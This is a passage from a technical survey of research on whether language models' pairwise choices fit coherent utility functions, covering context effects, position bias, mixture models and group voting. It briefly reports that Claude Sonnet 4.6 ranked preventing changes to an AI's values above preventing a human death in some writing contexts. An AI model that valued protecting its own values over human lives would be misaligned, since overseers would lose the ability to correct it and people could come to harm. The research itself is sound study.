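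Model size made little difference in that study. Qwen3.5 9B, with nine billion parameters, averaged 93.6 per cent, while GPT-5.4 mini averaged 94.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 93.4. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 92.0 per cent on the 500 mixed outcomes, because much of that study's list has an obvious order: saving more lives is better.

Nutter and colleagues used the method to measure damage from training, by comparing the decisiveness of different checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. They trained models on invented documents designed to instil a particular behaviour. In the usual approach, the researcher trains the finished chat model directly. In their alternative, grafting, the researcher trains an earlier checkpoint and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished model. Decisiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell in every case but fell less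 with grafting:

| Model | Before training | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

The figures for the first two models are averages over four behaviours, while the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes from one behaviour and one training run. This experiment changes a model and measures the result, so it gives better evidence about cause than the correlations with MMLU do. The results also complicate the scale trend, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash is newer than Llama 3.3 70B and has about four times as many parameters, but was less decisive before the training.

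Researchers appear to have published rankings for the strongest models of 2026, but no figures for fit or cycles. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries using thousands of forced choices by models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The rankings alone are not evidence of coherence, because even random choices can produce a ranking. Chawla and colleagues also argue that a single ranking can hide several different rankings.

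### Convergence between models

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models by computing the cosine similarity between each pair's lists of utilities. This is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Models with higher MMLU scores had more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

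Some of this convergence may only reflect better measurement. Suppose noise accounts for half the variance in the fitted utilities of each of two weak models. Even if their underlying utilities had a correlation of 0.9, the fitted ones would have a correlation of only 0.45. As the noise shrinks, the fitted correlation rises even if the models' preferences stay the same. The correlation of −0.98 in the table also makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because each point averages a model with its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score. Neighbouring points therefore share most of their models, which reduces the scatter.

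How much models agree may also depend on the type of outcome. It isn't surprising that models prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, but their utilities for 150 US policy proposals were also tightly clustered. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares short answers from 105 models, cites other evidence of convergence, including a finding that models' answers on creativity tests are far more alike than people's. By contrast, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found almost no correlation between the consumer choices of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

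If a group's members have similar utilities, they will agree on most questions before they vote or exchange a message. When two models' utilities are jointly normal with correlation r, the probability that they rank a random pair of outcomes the same way is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If r is 0.9, two models would agree on 86 per cent of pairs, and three models that correlate this strongly with one another would all agree on about 78 per cent. If a group of three such models always follows a unanimous view, any one member's ranking predicts at least 78 per cent of the group's choices. Even if the group settled the remaining pairs by tossing a coin, that ranking would predict about 89 per cent of all its choices on average, not far below the accuracy Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o alone.

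Instructions can reduce this agreement, even between copies of the same model. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. By the formula, a correlation of 0.13 gives agreement on 54 per cent of pairs. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities for a model's default assistant and six personas over 6,000 tasks, and each persona's utilities differed from the assistant's in a different way. A researcher should therefore fit each member separately, with the instructions it will have in the group, and then examine the group's choices on the pairs where the members disagree.

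## Whether fitted preferences survive a change of question, context or task

Most of the results so far come from one kind of question, a choice between two outcomes with no neutral option and no surrounding task. Later experiments changed the question. In some, the new choices don't follow a single ordering, which counts against the fit itself. In others, each setting needs a different utility function, which counts only against the fit's generality. In others, a model doesn't work any harder for the outcomes it ranks highly, which counts against reading utilities as motives. Generality matters most for groups, because a member that has just read its peers' arguments is no longer answering the bare question used to estimate its utilities.

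### Adding a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forced choice was partly responsible. They had GPT-4o rate its preference between every pair of the 11 countries from that analysis, three times in each order. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale, where it had to lean one way. When the scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all the countries got the same score.

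This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was indifferent all along. An indifferent respondent should lean each way equally often on the four-point scale, which would put the countries roughly level, and they weren't. GPT-4o may have had a lean too weak to report when it didn't have to pick a side. Or it may have learned in training not to express one, since developers have obvious reasons to want a chatbot to treat all lives as equal.

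On either explanation, the result counts against generality, because the ranking appears with one set of permitted answers and disappears with another. It also makes the exchange rates hard to take literally, because a model that valued one life ten times as highly as another should rarely have chosen the midpoint. The result isn't evidence against the fit, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not fit a utility function.

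Mahajan and colleagues found that many other models stay neutral when they can. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract, and allowed neutral answers. Depending on the model, 48.2 to 100 per cent of answers were neutral.

They then compared each model's ranking of the values with a second ranking, based on its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could stay neutral on the abstract questions, and only its decisive answers counted, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The forced answers apparently included both firm preferences, which carried over to the dilemmas, and weak ones, which didn't.

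When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them. This drop is weaker evidence than the improvement, because Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers before ranking the values. Some models gave almost only neutral answers, so their second ranking was based on very little data. The improvement shows why anyone who fits utilities to forced choices should separately check which pairs the model would leave undecided if allowed.

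### Position bias or indifference

Some models answer "A" on certain pairs of outcomes, whichever outcome carries that label. Mazeika and colleagues count such a pair as an even split. They argue in an appendix that a model with no preference still has to print a letter, and that always answering "A" is a habit it has learned for expressing indifference. Their evidence includes GPT-4o's choices between a car and various sums of money, and a comparison across a wide range of models in which fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders of the options. On pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o tends towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B".

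Critics regard the same behaviour as a bias. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, attributes it to the answer labels and treats it as a quirk of each model. It cites research in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the options came in random order. Telling a model about the random order, or having it reason first, doesn't remove the bias. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, whom it also cites, found that reordering the options lowered models' performance by 13 to 75 per cent. Those questions had correct answers, so indifference can't easily explain the drop, although ignorance of the answers might explain part of it.

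The improvement in fit doesn't settle the dispute, because it is expected under both accounts. Suppose the label "A" adds a small fixed bonus to the utility of whichever outcome carries it. The model then picks "A" whenever the two utilities differ by less than the bonus, and otherwise picks the outcome with the higher utility. Averaging over both orders removes most of the bonus's effect, so the fit improves even if the model is never indifferent. The car example also fits this account if the bonus exceeds the utility gap at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which estimates position bias separately from preferences, found that the bias had an effect mainly where two options were close in utility, as expected under both accounts.

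Testing more sums of money could help show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between the options. Suppose it answered "A" in both orders when choosing between the car and $2,500, and did the same with the car and $4,000, yet consistently chose $4,000 over $2,500. It could not be indifferent between the car and each sum, because it would then have to be indifferent between the two sums. If it answered "A" in both orders across a wide range of sums, that would suggest a label bonus or an inability to compare cars with money.

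The dispute matters mainly for outcomes that are close in the ranking, where averaging may record a small but real preference as a tie. It matters little for the overall fit or for outcomes that are far apart. It can also matter for groups that vote. If one member of a group of three always answers "A" and another always answers "B", their votes cancel out and the third member decides the question alone.

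### Changing the context

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini held up under changes that should not affect them. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions among long records of software work. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions.

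Models' answers to rating-scale surveys are less stable. Khan and colleagues reversed the answer scale, or had models reply with the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries in human surveys. Pairwise choice, averaged over both orders of the options, seems to avoid much of this instability.

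But none of Mazeika and colleagues' changes gave the model a reason to choose differently. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task the model was doing when it chose. In four of their five contexts, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A line before the options named the writing task, and a line after them told the model to reason within it. The fifth context was the question alone. The model could write up to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) before it answered.

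They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each context, making 122,500 choices in total. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each context and fixed the utility of "no change" at zero.

The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation would still be about 0.96 if nearly all of the 50 outcomes moved four places. The outcomes actually moved 2.5 places on average, and 60.8 per cent of them changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. That percentage is high partly because each outcome had ten pairs of contexts in which to show a change. Across all combinations of model, outcome and pair of contexts, 21.9 per cent showed a significant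 change.

Rankings changed most for outcomes without an obvious order. World events, such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, kept nearly the same order in every context. For outcomes about human lives in different regions, the correlation between the two most dissimilar contexts averaged 0.71 and was 0.42 for Qwen. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog and for none in the other three contexts.

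Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates, defined as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. It was 1.69 times for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 times for Claude, so the more capable model was less stable. Some of this spread would appear even if context had no effect, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. The ratio also becomes erratic when one utility is close to zero. These exchange rates aren't comparable with the ten-to-one rate for American and Japanese lives, which came from numbers of lives and a logarithmic curve.

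Chance is a less likely explanation for the changes in rank. In a companion experiment, the same models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for changing the temperature.

These results are evidence against utilities generalizing across contexts, not against their fit within each context. They may not show that a model's preferences change, since a model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what Reddit users would choose. Trhlik and colleagues don't separate the two possibilities. Either way, a researcher who wants to predict a model's choices needs utilities from the context in which it will work. Utilities from the bare question aren't a safe substitute, since it produced the second most unusual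 rankings of the five contexts, after the Reddit post.

### Making an outcome better or worse

A coherent respondent that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. The steps varied in quality or severity, not in quantity, so a ladder might offer a better generator but not more generators. After human checks and tests with GPT-5.5 as judge, 100 ladders remained.

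The researchers then compared each step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. For each statement, the seven steps produce a sequence of win rates, which passes if the rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would pass, but the sequence would fail if the fifth rate were 0.4.

On average, only 59.5 per cent of sequences passed across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the same models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so they seldom misunderstood the ladder. But although they preferred step five to step four, they sometimes chose step five less often than step four when each was compared with the same third outcome.

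Reasoning before answering helped most of the models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in both settings, which is evidence against the claim that coherence rises with scale.

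The pass rate can mislead, though, because a flat sequence passes. A model that rejects all seven steps in favour of the outside statement gets full credit even though it ignores the improvement. This probably helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average win rates barely rose along the ladders. With reasoning on, it had the highest pass rate, but only 58.0 per cent of its sequences showed a significant trend, the lowest share of any model. An untuned version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated its win rates from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, so exact ties were unlikely and even a tiny dip counted as a failure. Its win rates otherwise followed a rising curve closely. Without that model, the average pass rate is 62.8 per cent.

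Ajayi and colleagues got a much more favourable result from a simpler test, in which they predicted held-out choices from the step's position on the ladder and the identity of the outside statement. On average, the predictions ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.4 per cent with the steps shuffled.

This experiment comes closest of any in this section to counting against the fit itself. But a Thurstonian model with unequal variances can produce many of these failures. It cannot produce violations of weak stochastic transitivity, in which a language model usually picks step five over step four, and step four over the outside statement, but the outside statement over step five. The pass rate doesn't distinguish those violations from small dips. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were near 0 or 1, which suggests that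 a fair number of the reversals were large. A single utility function therefore seems to describe the broad order well but the order of neighbouring outcomes badly. High held-out accuracy on random pairs would not reveal the errors between neighbours.

### Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. All 28 of its fitted utility functions, covering seven models and four sets of outcomes, had passed the threshold of 0.85 for held-out accuracy. The researchers then gave each model a writing task framed as a competition and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

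Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the rewards. They read the entries in both orders, and the majority verdict counted. The full experiment had 8,400 pairs. The same procedure, with prompts that differed in other ways, tested whether the models that wrote the entries could vary their quality at all. The table gives the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, in which the judges preferred the first version named.

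| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward against low-ranked reward | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

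The rewards made no detectable difference for any model on any task. The 95 per cent interval for all tasks together runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which excludes a large effect but not a small one. For grant abstracts alone, the upper end of the interval is 58.3 per cent. Rewards that were further apart in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help.

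The other comparisons rule out some simple explanations. A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they were able to do better. Harmful causes made the work worse, so the models also took the sponsor's cause into account. But the drop for harmful causes may come from training against helping with harmful projects, which would make it weak evidence of how a model treats a cause it merely ranks low. Training could also have made effort insensitive to rewards. In that case, a model could work equally hard for every cause and still have preferences among them, just as a conscientious translator does equally good work for every client but still cares what the clients do with it.

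The result doesn't undermine the fit, but it is evidence against interpreting utilities as motives, at least for effort on writing tasks. Utilities may still predict other behaviour. The paper cites a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice and refusals are choices between options, so preferences may carry over from one choice to another without affecting how much effort a model puts into a task.

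### Fitting costs to medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fits preferences to decisions instead of to statements about which outcome is better. Each language model read a patient's details and then diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then searched for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given those probabilities. Like Bradley-Terry, the fitted model uses the logistic form and doesn't determine the unit in which the penalties are measured, so only their ratios are meaningful.

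Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is p, a diagnosis has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and ruling the illness out has an expected penalty of 4p. A model that minimises the expected penalty rules the illness out when p is below 0.125, diagnoses it when p is above 0.5, and defers in between. A model that defers more often than this must assign deferral a lower penalty or use different probabilities.

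Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic problems, including heart disease and fever in children. The fitted costs, combined with each model's own probabilities, matched between 61 and 82 per cent of its decisions. The costs that the models reported they would use matched only 24 to 58 per cent. These results moderately support the fit and suggest that a model's choices are a better guide to its preferences than its own reports. However, some of the matches were easy to achieve, because in several settings a model deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral predicts that.

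The researchers also used the fitted costs to predict what would happen when they changed the prompt, which is a stronger test than matching past decisions. In one change, they told the model which costs to apply, and its fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, though often too little or too far. The predicted and actual improvements in decisions had a correlation of 0.56. Mahajan and colleagues had less success when they put a model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions. Its choices in the dilemmas often agreed less with that ranking afterwards. The results may differ because three costs are easier to follow than 16 values.

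For the other change, Yamin and colleagues gave the models the true probability of illness. If the fitted costs were stable, better probabilities should have improved decisions by a predictable amount, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only when the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, so the higher figure is closer to a description of those decisions than a forecast. Given the true probability, the models deferred less, as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferral. Their decisions also became more consistent, and fitted costs matched 90 to 99 per cent of them.

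The fit was best under the prompt that had changed the apparent preferences. This is evidence against generality and against treating the fitted costs as fixed motives behind all of a model's decisions. It is a particular problem for orchestrated groups, in which workers pass their estimates to the agent that decides. Adding a worker that reports a probability could change the costs a researcher fits to the group's decisions, even if the orchestrator and its instructions stay the same.

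## Tests of whether one ordering is enough for one model

A model's repeated answers could come from several orderings even when the question, context and task stay the same. Chawla and colleagues looked for this in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks required a judgement about which of two jokes is funnier or which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice (a dilemma from the Moral Machine, an experiment with human participants). The other two had correct answers, with models choosing the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In each task, every model saw all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

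### Testing for excess violations

Chance alone makes some choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. To find out how much of the average shortfall it could explain, Chawla and colleagues simulated a respondent with a single ordering:

1. They computed each item's average share of wins against all the others.
2. They fitted a curve that turns the difference between two items' averages into a choice probability. The curve could take any shape, as long as it never fell and gave one half when the averages were equal.
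3. They drew 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and measured the shortfall in each.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

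When the researchers repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, the median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Both are statistically significant, but the first is too small to matter.

However, fixing the order doesn't remove position bias. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and being listed first adds 0.8. If C is always listed before A and B, and A before B, the effective gaps are 1.8 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 1.2 for A over C. The respondent then chooses A over C less often than A over B, which violates the strong form even though the respondent has only one preference ordering. The main test avoids this problem by pooling both orders, but it also pools the four wordings. Fixing the wording and averaging the two orders would control for both.

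The simulation is also approximate, because two items a fixed distance apart in utility differ more in their average share of wins when many other items lie near them. A curve based on those averages can therefore misstate the probabilities even for a respondent with one ordering. Repeating the whole test on simulated respondents with known utilities would show how often it wrongly rejects a single ordering.

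### The mixture model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that models choose as if they contained several orderings. In their mixture Bradley-Terry model, each choice begins with a random draw of one component. Component k has a fixed weight πk, its own score for every item, and a probability αk of answering at random:

P(x over y) = Σk πk [αk/2 + (1 − αk) · e^(sxk) / (e^(sxk) + e^(syk))]

Suppose the first component has a weight of 0.7 and the second has a weight of 0.3. When they don't answer at random, the first picks x 90 per cent of the time and the second picks x 20 per cent of the time. If both answer at random in one case out of ten, the model picks x with probability 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.23, or 0.67.

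The researchers call this view of a language model a "parliament of thoughts". They argue that a model learns from text by millions of authors with conflicting values, and then from the feedback of many annotators. They claim only that the model behaves as if it had several orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism behind its choices.

The researchers allowed up to five components and computed an effective number of components from the weights. Two equally weighted components count as 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as 1.38. An asterisk marks results for which the fitting procedure failed their own checks.

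| Respondent | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
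| Human participants | 2.57 | – | – | – |

Some components are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering on the Moral Machine gives priority to saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The largest human component, which has a weight of 59 per cent, is similar, with a rank correlation of 0.68. A second human component, with a weight of 26 per cent, gives priority to doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Gemma 3 12B's components are harder to interpret. One gives high priority to pregnant women but low priority to a child in a pushchair.

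The highest counts are the least certain. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the limit of five, and in simulations the procedure recovered the true components less well when there were five. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that exact choice probabilities almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry components if there are at least five items, but many related questions remain open, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026).

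Separate pairwise answers reveal little about a mixture of orderings because each answer may come from a different ordering, and the data don't show which answers came from the same one. Asking a model to rank ten items in a single reply might help, since the whole list would probably come from one ordering. But the model might just be keeping the end of its list consistent with the beginning.

### Predicting held-out choices

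A mixture with five components has about 250 adjustable numbers, so it could fit well merely because it is flexible. To check, Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture with two single-ordering models, one of which allowed random answers. They divided the pairs into five parts, fitted each model to four and predicted the choices in the fifth. The mixture did as well or better in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

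The paper's table doesn't support its explanation that the gains are small on jokes and cities because the models have nearly one component on those tasks. Five of the seven models have an effective count above 1.6 on jokes, and OLMo 3 7B has 4.86 on city populations. So the procedure can report several components on a task where they barely improve predictions.

The number of components does not track the size of the violations that the mixture is supposed to explain. DeepSeek-R1 has an excess shortfall of 0.078 on the Moral Machine and 4.89 components. OLMo 3 7B has an excess shortfall of 0.077 on half-lives but only one component. A single Bradley-Terry component cannot violate the strong form, even with random answers added, so something else must be producing OLMo's violations.

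### One ordering with unequal noise

One candidate is a separate variance for each item, as in the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Like a mixture, that model can violate the strong form, but the two differ in what other patterns they can produce:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | One ordering, equal variances | One ordering, unequal variances | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
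| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.84 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.74 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The last two rows come from *Is Complexity the Problem?*. Three equally common orderings can produce the third row, just as three voters can produce a voting cycle. No mixture of orderings can produce the fourth row, because if 90 per cent of the draws rank A above B and 90 per cent rank B above C, at least 80 per cent must do both, and all of those rank A above C. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the general rule that the sum of the first two probabilities minus the third cannot exceed 1.

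The average shortfall doesn't distinguish the second row from the third, so it cannot show whether a model needs several orderings or only unequal variances. Reliable majority cycles, as in the third row, would rule out the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues. GPT-OSS 20B's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman may form such a cycle, but 50 items form 19,600 triples, and a few cycles will appear by chance when some choices are nearly even. A better test would count the cycles and compare the total with the number a fitted Thurstonian model produces.

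The held-out comparison has the same gap, because all its models are versions of Bradley-Terry. A Thurstonian model with unequal variances would need only about 100 parameters for 50 items. If it predicted held-out choices as well as the mixture, there would be little reason to prefer several orderings over one.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, correlated noise, which their method cannot distinguish from multiple components. If the correlation is between the utilities of different items, majority cycles would still help distinguish the two, because a Thurstonian model with correlated draws satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity and so cannot produce such cycles, as He and Natenzon show in *Moderate Utility* (2023). More general kinds of noise can produce them, however. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) uses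 dice with different means and very different variances to illustrate why it matters whether the noise is identically distributed. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review by Manuela Cattelan, describes models that allow for dependence between comparisons and yield a single ranking even when the choices are systematically intransitive.

Statistics alone may therefore not settle how many orderings a model has. Chawla and colleagues say that their components have not yet been independently validated, and suggest looking for them in models' written reasoning or internal activations. If DeepSeek-R1 gave different kinds of reasons when different components seemed to determine its choices, that would be much better evidence for a parliament than the number of components.

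### Several orderings on factual questions

Four of the seven models clearly have more than one component on city populations, and four do on half-lives. These are matters of fact, so conflicting values can't explain the extra components. Chawla and colleagues attribute them to "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1's main component ranks it 41st of the 50 cities, and two others, with weights of 29 and 12 per cent, rank it third. Triples that include Denver violate the strong form 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent.

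A single ordering could explain much of this if Denver had a large variance. The split between third and 41st place looks more like two distinct beliefs than a normal distribution, but even two beliefs about one city would fall far short of two value systems.

People also violate the strong form on questions with correct answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo that He and Natenzon describe, prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. They picked a slightly larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time when the two had similar shapes, but only 67 per cent of the time when the smaller one was replaced with another of the same area and a very different shape. The inmates presumably all wanted to pick the larger rectangle, so the difficulty of the comparison explains the gap better than differences in taste.

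For the Moral Machine, Chawla and colleagues interpret multiple components as plural values. The statistical pattern is the same as for cities and isotopes, so this interpretation depends on the subject of the questions, not on the fit. A model could be confused about moral dilemmas too. For example, it might sometimes choose whom to save when asked whom to sacrifice, which would produce a second component with the opposite ordering. The mixture also has no term for wording, so some components may reflect differences between the four prompts.

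### Testing answers in dollars

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues at Cornell and Georgia Tech (2026) used prices instead of choices to test for a single utility function. They gave six models a short description of a user's priorities and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. In the first kind, the model had to state the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, it saw two items with listed prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

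If a single utility function produces the model's answers, its answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model says the user would pay up to $400 for flight A, listed at $300, and up to $350 for flight B, listed at $200. A is then worth $100 more than its price and B $150 more, so B's price could rise by $50 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model is asked how much B's price could rise before that point and answers $90, no set of dollar values fits all three answers.

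Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and averaged the answers. For each of nine combinations of product and user, they fitted a separate dollar value for every item to these averages. They then simulated answers from those values to see how large an error would arise by chance. The table shows in how many of the nine cases they rejected a single utility function, and the typical error as a percentage of the listed prices. It also shows how often a direct comparison of two offers differed significantly from the one implied by the separate valuations.

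| Model | Cases rejected | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Comparisons that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% |

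Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest rejections but the largest errors on flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more when a question was repeated, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. The errors for hotels were high partly because there were only three rooms, so three values had to account for 23 questions, while the flights had 19 values for 38 questions.

A model can fail this test and still have a consistent ordering, because the test also requires the dollar amounts to add up. The two methods ranked different offers higher, each with statistical confidence, in only 2 to 12.5 per cent of the 48 comparisons for each model. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user regardless of how much the user has already spent. It measures a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, which may be less consistent than the model's own choices.

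A parliament of thoughts, in which a model's answers come from a mix of utility functions, doesn't explain these failures. If half of the answers came from one function and half from another, and each function was consistent in dollars, the average answers would match the average of the two functions and the model would pass. So the weights or the utilities must change with the question, or the answers must not come from utilities at all. The type of question seems to matter most. Ford and colleagues also used only the second kind of question to compare direct answers about two offers with the sum of smaller steps between them. For every model, the direct answers and the sums disagreed significantly less often than answers to the two kinds of question did.

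### Counting choosers

The mixture formula also describes a collective with a random-member rule, in which a randomly drawn member decides each question. Choice probabilities alone cannot distinguish such a collective from a single model whose answers vary in the same way. Psychologists also do not take several orderings as a sign of several people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies a mixture of orderings to one person at a time, using up to 15 choices between each pair of five items. The researchers interpret the components as states that the person moves between.

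The number of components can be higher or lower than the number of agents. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the choices of one copy of DeepSeek-R1 have nearly five components, while those of a crowd of human participants have fewer than three. Five copies of Gemma 4 31B voting on the same dilemmas would probably have only one. Five components in the choices of a five-member group therefore don't necessarily correspond to its members, and finding a single component doesn't show that the members have become one agent. Fitting the same mixture to each member alone, on the same questions, would at least show how many components each had before joining the group.

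## When a group's choices can and cannot form one ordering

Even if every member of a group always chooses according to a complete, transitive ranking, the group's choices may not fit any single ordering. Whether they do depends on how the members' rankings differ and on the decision rule.

### Majority votes and cycles

Take three members and three outcomes:

- Member 1 ranks them A, B, C.
- Member 2 ranks them B, C, A.
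- Member 3 ranks them C, A, B.

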